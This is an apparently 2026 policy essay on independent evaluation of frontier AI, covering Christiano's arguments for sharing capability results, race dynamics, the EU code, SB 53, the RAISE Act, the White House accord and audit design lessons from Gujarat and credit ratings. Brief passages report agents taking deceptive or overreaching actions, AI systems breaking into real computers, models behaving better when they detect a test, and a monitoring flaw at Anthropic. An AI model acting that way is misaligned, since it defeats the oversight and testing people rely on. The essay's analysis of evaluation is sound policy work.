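Safety researchers were arguing about this before METR published its graph. When ARC Evals issued its first public report in 2023, it left out transcripts and details of its agents. Paul Christiano, who ran its parent organisation, wanted it to publish much more. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) accepted that sharing could speed up progress by showing investors that they had underestimated AI and by helping researchers see what to improve. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were still five to ten times as large as the harms.

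He expected the benefits to come from fewer surprises. Developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions, and governments respond to clear evidence of dangerous abilities. Developers already know roughly what their models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. He also doubted that researchers needed evaluators' help to discover better techniques. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently found that it did better when it reasoned step by step, and OpenAI had discussed the idea before training it.

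His more unusual argument was that faster progress now would mean slower progress later, because companies would use up the easy improvements and find it harder to keep increasing their spending. It comes down to a small sum:

net benefit of one day's acceleration = r × v − 1

Here r is the number of days regained later through slower progress, and v is how many times more valuable a day is later, when researchers have powerful models to study. Christiano guessed that r is 0.5 for work on AI agents and that v is about 2 for technical safety research, which makes the net benefit zero. He thought v might be even higher for policy. If r were only 0.2 and v were still 2, the same acceleration would lose the equivalent of 0.6 of a day.

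Later evidence has weakened some of Christiano's claims. He thought agents built from language models were unusually safe because they worked in steps that people could follow, and that they might become about as useful as people before they seriously gamed their goals. One commenter on his essay, who still favoured sharing information, expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning over whole tasks, which was closer to what happened. Reinforcement learning drove much of the later progress in coding, and by 2026 METR was finding that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions". However, Christiano's argument for sharing information does not depend on agents being safe, because he thought the benefits would outweigh the harms even if they were not.

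The objection that acceleration causes further acceleration is more serious. Christiano considered it in a footnote and thought the evidence was against it. But if AI is now responsible for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, as METR tentatively estimates, then a developer that reaches a capable model sooner also gets its help with research sooner, which would make r smaller and perhaps negative.

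He also treated a score mainly as information. OpenAI and Anthropic may learn little about their own models from METR's graph, but each can still want to place above the other because customers and investors look at the graph too.

### Would rivals race less if they knew more?

Defenders of evaluations reply that without a shared measure of capabilities, companies would race on the basis of rumours. A company that wrongly believed it was behind might cut safety work to catch up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examined this with a mathematical model in which two developers each decide how much safety to give up for performance. They compared races in which capabilities were unknown, known only to the developer that had them, or public.

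The answer depended on how "decisive" the race was, meaning how reliably the more capable developer wins. A standard formula from the economics of contests shows the idea:

P(A wins) = a^d / (a^d + b^d)

Here a and b are the two developers' capabilities and d is the decisiveness. Suppose a is 60 and b is 40. The stronger developer then wins 50% of the time if d is 0, 60% if d is 1, and about 88% if d is 5.

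Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled a race between two developers. When luck played a large part, neither developer gained much by cutting corners, and the researchers found no danger whether capabilities were public or not. As luck mattered less, private knowledge was at first the most dangerous. Public knowledge became the most dangerous only when luck played very little part, because two developers who knew they were close would give up safety for a small edge. The researchers warned against relying too much on any single model, including theirs.

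Whether METR's graph calms the race therefore depends partly on whether AI is about to automate AI research. If a small lead lets a company improve its models faster and faster, that lead largely determines who wins, and publishing the scores could make the race worse. The graph also can't end rumours about unreleased models, which matter most to competitors, because METR adds a model only after its public release.

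### Would models have come out later without outside tests?

An outside test speeds up a release only if a good result saves the company more waiting than the test adds. There seems to be no study that measures either amount, but the dates suggest that both are usually small.

Outside tests take days or weeks. The system card for GPT-6.2 came out 75 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A two-week test would have taken up almost a fifth of those 75 days if OpenAI had stopped all other work for it. But companies can run their own tests and finish the product while the outsiders work. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 ended 47 days before the system card came out, so Anthropic was evidently not waiting for METR.

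Even a full two-week delay would slow the overall pace only slightly. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the best public model at any moment would have a horizon about 8% shorter, or roughly 25 hours instead of 27. The company could also keep training its next model during the delay.

A good evaluation result speeds up a release only if the company would otherwise have delayed it. None of the three safety frameworks requires a company to wait for an outsider's approval. A good result could save more time where a government wants to see a model first, as reportedly happened with Fable 5. Public information doesn't show whether, without the test, Anthropic would have launched on the same day or spent weeks negotiating with officials.

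The publicity could matter more than whether a model is released two weeks earlier or later, because extra investment pays for the computing behind every later model. The publicity would also continue if evaluators stopped testing models before release and regularly assessed whole companies instead, as METR prefers for risks from misalignment. Those assessments would not delay or approve releases, but investors could still read the results.

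## What do laws and government agreements require of outside evaluators?

None of the companies' own safety frameworks requires a developer to wait for an outsider's approval, but a government could require this. Several recent laws and agreements mention outside evaluation. Two explicitly ask for it, the EU's code of practice and the White House accord of September 2026, but companies can decline to sign either.

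| Text | Does it call for outside evaluation? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who sees the result? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Yes, for companies that sign, with two exceptions | The company | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | The company reconsiders the risk; the European Commission can demand changes, restrict the model or impose a fine |
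| California's SB 53 | No, but companies must disclose how far they used outsiders | The company | The public, in the company's own summary | Nothing specific |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, with disclosure duties close to California's | The company | The public, in the company's own summary | Nothing specific |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | It offers government testing, which companies may decline | The government does the testing | The government and the company, in confidence | Nothing automatic |
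| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Yes, as a voluntary promise | The company | A committee of the company's board | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem; no penalty |
| Senator Warner's bill, blocked on 29 September 2026 | It would give a government board access 45 days before release | The government | The board | The board could enforce its own standards |

### The European code

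The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but it doesn't require an outsider to do the testing. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

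Under that chapter, a company must have independent evaluators test a model for severe, large-scale dangers, as well as running its own tests. The company picks the evaluators, who need expertise in the danger they are testing for and suitable information security, and who must agree to protect commercial secrets.

A company can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when it can show that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

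The second exception makes sense while good evaluators are scarce, because without it a shortage could hold up a safe model indefinitely. But a company might also fail to find an evaluator because it offered poor terms, such as three days with the model and a company veto over the report. The AI Office would have to examine the company's search closely to tell which was the reason.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the results in a report on the model. Companies publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Commission doesn't have to accept its decision. Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide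 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other text in the table gives a public authority that much power over a model.

The Commission could not use these enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, so the code depended on companies' goodwill for its first year. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

A legal right to test a model is also less useful if another government can stop the developer from sharing it, as the Commission's dealings with Anthropic that spring show. PPC Land (2026) reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement on access to Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model with hacking capabilities. According to people familiar with the talks, Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed the American government's permission to share the model. Only selected organisations could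 use Mythos at the time, so the Commission might have had more leverage with a model on general sale in Europe.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

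An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The year before, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, that also required audits.

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, by up to $1 million per violation. If a company has promised outside tests and skips them, California's attorney general can sue. This makes existing promises more binding but gives companies a reason to promise less. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter a company from inventing a favourable outside result. The ban would be harder to use against a summary that is accurate but leaves out an awkward finding, as Anthropic's summary of METR's work on Mythos 5 did.

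New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an evaluator's report could have become evidence that a release was illegal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and largely follows California's. Developers must publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

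EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require third-party audits of frontier developers, which both states declined to do. In exchange, it would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. One safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Someone who cares mainly about outside evaluation might still accept the exchange, because the state laws don't require any. The exchange would look worse if the audits turned out to be weak, since the states could not step in until the three years were up.

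### The June 2026 order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing by the federal government. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability, which the NSA's director uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together.

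The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. EY notes that officials can raise concerns with the developer in confidence, but the developer is free to ignore them. The benchmarks measure hacking, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but dangerous in biology could also fall outside the process.

Joe Biden's administration required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked that requirement on the first day of his second term. PPC Land calls the June order a voluntary version of almost exactly what he had abolished. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump was due to sign it in May but held off after the industry objected.

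Craig McDonogh, the founder of Ethicore Advisors, argued that careful companies would take part and receive a government endorsement, while careless ones would decline without consequences. The critics make a similar complaint about private evaluators, but the government's name probably carries more weight than METR's, and the public cannot see what the model had to pass. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expected American developers to volunteer, "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". But McDonogh thought that voluntary checks tend to become expected and eventually mandatory, especially if an unchecked model later causes harm. Some opponents of the order feared this too.

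The order did not make the government's behaviour predictable. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. In August, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four fellow Democrats demanded answers about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

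### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The text is one page long.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

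1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
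4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Under the accord, an outside evaluator checks the company's controls, and could do the whole job without running a capability test. In some ways this is an improvement on testing models, because the checks cover training and internal use, where METR thinks much of the danger lies. But a favourable report would mean only that the controls worked as the company had designed them, and they could still be too weak for the model.

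The auditor reports bad news to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to tell the public or the government. It sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor or never hires one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that falsely claimed to have complied might still be violating ordinary laws against deceiving customers or investors.

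The third layer may require little new from some signatories. METR had already assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally, and in November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would begin work inside the company. The accord could change more at xAI and Nvidia, which METR's assessment did not cover.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance,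 according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. An audit compares a company's conduct with a stated standard, but the company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards. The company writes those standards itself. It might naturally ask its new auditor for help in January, and the auditor would then end up checking its own work.

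Avani Desai had warned about that conflict of interest a month earlier in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune (Desai, 2026). She called the accord encouraging but objected that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how evaluators should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She described a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

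Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and Fortune disclosed this above her article. Schellman would probably gain if the accord required accredited auditors, and a nonprofit without accreditation might lose work. Her description of the gap is still correct, and it is easy to check against the accord's one page of text. Her interest matters more when she discusses remedies, because "independent" could mean several things. METR refuses money from frontier developers but depends on them for access. An accredited firm has professional rules and outside quality reviews, but its clients pay it. The accord would accept either one, as well as a consultancy with neither safeguard.

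### The bill that failed the same day

A few hours before the White House released the accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Under the bill, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and have safety plans in place. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

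Warner had introduced an earlier bill in July. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would have required developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for noncompliance. By September he had more than doubled the notice period and moved the work to a civilian department.

Forty-five days is much longer than outside evaluators usually get. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. A 45-day wait would also slow the industry noticeably. If the time horizons METR measures double every 3.6 months, delaying every release by 45 days would make the best public model's horizon about 25% shorter at any moment, or roughly 20 hours instead of 27. Companies could reduce the delay by handing over unfinished models, but the board would then be testing versions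 that customers would never use.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the growing number of differing state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the United States was competing with China.

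If officials had to convince a court before holding back a model, the government would bear the burden of proof, and an inconclusive test would usually favour release. If developers instead had to satisfy the board before releasing a model, the same test would favour waiting.

### Did the accord displace a law or prepare one?

Critics of evaluation fear that voluntary checks replace binding rules. On 29 September, the companies promised to police themselves the same day a mandatory bill failed. The timing of the Senate's own negotiations makes this a much less clear example of replacement than it first appears.

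Cruz had been working on a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. The prospects seemed good in mid-September, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, which is more than Roll Call describes in Warner's bill. But disagreements about how far to go had already returned by 11 September. Early on 29 September, before anyone signed the accord, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

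The signing therefore can't have caused the standstill. Senators may have known the accord was coming and felt less urgency, but none of them gave this as a reason. Cruz's public objections to Warner's bill were not based on the accord either. A request for unanimous consent on a contested bill would probably have failed in any week.

The better evidence for displacement comes from people who already opposed regulation. After the White House meeting, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. He praised the companies' statement of principles, with its layers of internal and external review, rather than describing what a future law should contain. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves,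 Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

These men had resisted regulation before the accord existed, so it probably did not change their minds, but it did give them a better answer for worried voters. They can now say that "the companies have agreed to independent auditors" instead of saying that Congress is still thinking. The earlier experiments on environmental programmes suggest that such an answer works best when almost the whole industry has joined, and the accord includes most of the leading American developers.

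Some evidence also suggests that the accord prepared the way for a law. Mascellino notes that its text leaves open turning the companies' promises into law later. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, spoke of starting a process in which the industry would work out rules it could accept and perhaps some form of certification. Legislators could adopt the four layers and add what the accord leaves out, such as a definition of independence and a penalty.

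The accord also failed to satisfy the senators who wanted more. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an article on the same day calling for mandatory national security testing before deployment. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who sponsored the bill with Warner, asked whether companies heading for enormous share sales could be trusted to regulate themselves. He wanted Congress to take up the subject after the election. Belmore (2026) reported two days later, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that Warner had also promised to keep pushing his bill.

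On this evidence, the accord gave opponents of regulation an excuse but did not defeat a law that was about to pass. Whether it prepared the way for a later law depends on what Congress does next. If a later bill makes the third layer compulsory, Tillis's view will look right. If the companies hire their auditors and leading Republicans then cite those auditors as a reason to wait, the critics will have a much better case than they had in September.

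### What evaluators contributed

Defenders of evaluation often reply to critics like Alfour that evaluators helped make regulation possible, and evaluators did influence some of the laws. In 2023 the team that became METR developed and promoted the idea that companies should publish policies tying dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adopted such policies, and the EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all now call for them. Barnes had hoped that friendly companies would go first and governments would follow, which is what happened with these policies.

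Governments have not set the concrete line she wanted. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and follow it, but lets the developer decide where the line is and whether to change it.

Two of the independent experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety rules, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had previously worked on the UK institute, which Rajkumar helped to found. Their evaluation background may help explain why the code is so specific about outside testing. However, hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners also commented on the drafts, and no public record shows who secured which clause.

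The evidence that evaluators' work led to the June order is weaker. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations described an administration alarmed by Mythos's ability to find and exploit hidden software flaws, and PPC Land reports that the model played a direct role in the order. The UK institute had partly confirmed that ability in April, but only after Anthropic had announced it. The order also gave the deciding role to the NSA rather than to CAISI, the American government's specialist evaluator, which had announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only a month before.

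In September the pressure for action came largely from incidents in which AI systems had broken into real computers. Under the accord, companies are to stop their models from doing this, and Mascellino connects that wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, cited such disclosures when he spoke in support of Warner's bill. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had added to the debate, and Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn had urged senators to act that month. But the legislators who spoke on 29 September talked about incidents and share sales, and Roll Call quotes none of them citing a capability test.

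The evaluators' most practical contribution may be that they already existed when the accord asked for an "auditor or evaluator". Several organisations were doing something like that work, so six companies could plausibly agree to hire one within a month. A legislator drafting the same requirement in 2022 would have had no evaluators to name. This supports the argument that a law needs working evaluators first, but their availability also made it easy for the White House to offer a voluntary promise.

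## Which rules would let outside evaluation restrain companies?

Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor, pays it and decides what to do about its findings. Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades. Economists ran a randomised experiment in one of them to test whether different rules would make auditors more honest.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

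The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, and many hire and pay a private firm to do it. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, which for most of them was well below the cost of taking the measurements properly, and some auditors evidently weren't taking them.

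In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year test of different rules, which they ran with the state regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories around two cities under the new rules, and assigned each of these an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

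Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules, mostly at the dirtiest. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

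Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not measure how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, and a simple inequality shows why. An auditor profits from a lenient report when:

g > q × L

An auditor has a financial reason to be honest only if the chance that a check exposes a lenient report, multiplied by what the auditor would then lose, exceeds the value of the future business that leniency brings. If leniency is worth $100,000 and checks expose one lenient report in five, the auditor must stand to lose more than $500,000. If someone other than the developer assigns the work at random, leniency brings almost no future business, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

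Gujarat's pollution audits differ from AI evaluations in several ways. Engineers could check a pollutant's true concentration by measuring it again with the same equipment. A second team that repeats a capability test with the same weak elicitation will confirm the wrong answer, so paying AI evaluators for agreeing with each other could reward a shared mistake. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, whereas only a few organisations can examine a frontier developer's safeguards in depth, so random assignment would often pick the same one again. Finally, Gujarat's auditors were inventing results. Nobody has caught METR or the UK institute doing that, and the complaints about them concern limited access and cautious wording.

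AI evaluations share one difficulty with the factory audits. The factories knew when their auditors were coming and could have run their filters harder that day, and a model might likewise behave better when it detects a test.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they built out of mortgages. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and many top-rated securities collapsed with the housing market.

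The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that the failures of credit rating agencies were "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". It found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, flawed computer models, the pursuit of market share, a lack of resources and weak public oversight. Changing who paid would therefore have removed only one of the causes.

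Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence that payment matters, from a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

Frontier developers have less reason than the banks had to shop for a good result. Investors and regulators relied on ratings, so a bank needed a good one to sell its securities, while an AI company can usually release a model without any outside evaluation. If a law made a favourable report compulsory, developers would have as much reason as the banks had to look for the most lenient evaluator, so legislators who require evaluations also need to decide who picks the evaluator.

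### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies should neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly. The law would require developers to pay into a common fund in advance. For each evaluation, an independent administrator would invite bids from licensed evaluators, consider their expertise and security before their prices, and assign one to the job. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not choose the replacement. The administrator would pay the evaluator as it completed each stage of work, whatever the results.

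Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. These repeat tests are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's return visits. The design borrows from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American public companies and charges those companies compulsory fees.

A voluntary fund could start sooner. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring in the founding members and provide the first capital. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, and a company that disliked the findings could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in the trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the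 company's decisions about what users may post. Meta cannot take back money it has put in, but the board depends on Meta to keep adding more.

Pooled funding would help most with firms such as Irregular and Apollo Research, whose clients pay them. It would do little for METR, which depends on developers for access rather than money. That dependence would end only if the administrator's decision obliged the company to give the evaluator access.

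The scheme could also be slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, and a round of bidding for each one could take up much of that time. The administrator could instead appoint an evaluator to a company for two or three years, but that would give the evaluator and the company time to grow close. A single administrator is also attractive to lobbyists, because whoever influences it influences every evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies and evaluators out of the administrator's governance and publish a yearly audit of its accounts.

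Another option is to have civil servants do the evaluation work. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues favour having governments develop tests that need classified information or a lot of independence from the companies. They warn that this is expensive and does nothing to build a wider field of evaluators. They also suggest that public bodies could broker access, or require companies to give it to particular outside evaluators. Such measures would help METR more than new funding would.

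### How much the evaluator sees

An independent evaluator can still produce a misleading report if the company shows it too little. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025 that sets minimum conditions for a credible evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions. Evaluators need at least the freedom to ask the model any question, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough time, and enough computing power to explore unexpected results. They must control what and how they test and how they present the results, and be open about their methods. The standard would also exclude anyone who holds shares in the company being evaluated, or whose immediate family does.

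AEF-1 sets minimum standards for a single evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for audits of whole companies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much confidence an audit can provide. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

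A published level would make it harder for a company to pass off a brief review as a thorough audit. But readers could mistake AAL-2 for a grade of the model. The level describes only how closely the auditors looked, and a thorough audit may well conclude that a company is dangerous.

The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would also look at a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the assumptions behind it and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, so a company could not keep citing a favourable report after changing its model or its monitoring.

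Audits at AAL-2 would require much deeper access than evaluators usually get. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators work inside the company, that they see what its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, and that the company explain any request it refuses. The paper describes an example from METR's three weeks at Anthropic, where changing a single setting made Anthropic's systems misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

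European officials may get similar access by law. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, describes draft rules that define the European Commission's powers to examine models. Those powers would cover a model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access the company gives its own employees.

The main drawback of deep access is the risk of leaks. Evaluators working in a company's offices will overhear conversations and pick up engineering know-how that a competitor would value, although working on-site does avoid the risk of sending login details for a sensitive system over the internet. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised rooms, company-owned computers and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a rival. Some senior American bank examiners must already wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.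 But waiting periods would put some people off becoming evaluators, and there are already too few.

Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators will make it normal to work on the developers' terms. Evaluators and developers already tend to agree about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to spend more time on AI in ordinary use, such as screening job applicants, and less on catastrophes. Some of them run organisations that could win that work, but their point about shared assumptions is fair, because an evaluator and a developer who both expect danger from biological weapons may both overlook other risks.

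An evaluator should also be able to return "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, and an arbitrator should settle disputes over access. A company could then no longer get a clean report by withholding evidence.

### Common test methods

Even honest evaluators with good access can produce results that nobody can compare. On one popular coding benchmark, OpenAI reported scores using 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic used all 500 for some of its models. Differences like this also make it easier for a company to choose whichever method gives its model the best score.

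The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published shared practices for automated evaluations in July 2026. They do not cover tests of safeguards or agents, which matter more for many of the dangers in dispute. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute has contributed to the network's work on openness by recommending that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold details that could help an attacker or leak into a model's training data. If evaluators followed this advice, outsiders would still have to trust some of the most important tests without being able to check them fully.

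Evaluators who share a method also share its faults. In 2025 the network jointly tested AI agents in several languages and used other models to score some of the results. Adan and colleagues report that this automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so every country that adopted it would have had the same weakness in those languages. Kalkar and colleagues recommend checking that a method measures what evaluators claim before making it compulsory. They also recommend that evaluators admit when no reliable method exists. Evaluators might often have to do so for hidden misalignment.

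### A right to publish

Evaluators who need a company's permission to publish may have to withhold a serious finding. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep editorial control. The company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether any removal affected the conclusions. This would formalise the best of METR's current arrangements and prevent the company from editing a report's tone.

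But Charnock and colleagues also mention contracts that would let a company withdraw before publication as one way to reassure nervous developers. A company could then withdraw without the public finding out, as METR's Frontier Risk Report allowed, unless the public already knew that an evaluation was under way.

Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the body that licenses evaluators, and to a regulator or court if the company needs to correct something. Everyone else would get a short statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits. This protects trade secrets, but a short statement is also the format most likely to make a model look safer than the evidence shows. It would work better if the law required companies to put the limits next to the result wherever they quoted it.

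Publication also puts companies that volunteer at a disadvantage. An evaluator may find that a monitoring system the company praised in public had failed, while a rival that refused to take part reveals nothing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage developers from joining or from granting deep access. A contract between one company and one evaluator cannot remove this disadvantage, but a law that applied to every large developer would.

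### Legal protection

An outsider who attacks a model's safeguards to test them may break the company's terms of use and could lose access or face a lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop where experts called for legal protection for third-party evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", rules that shield people from legal action over good-faith research or auditing. To qualify, evaluators would have to follow established good practice. Such protection could matter most to small teams that test public models without an invitation and cannot afford a lawyer.

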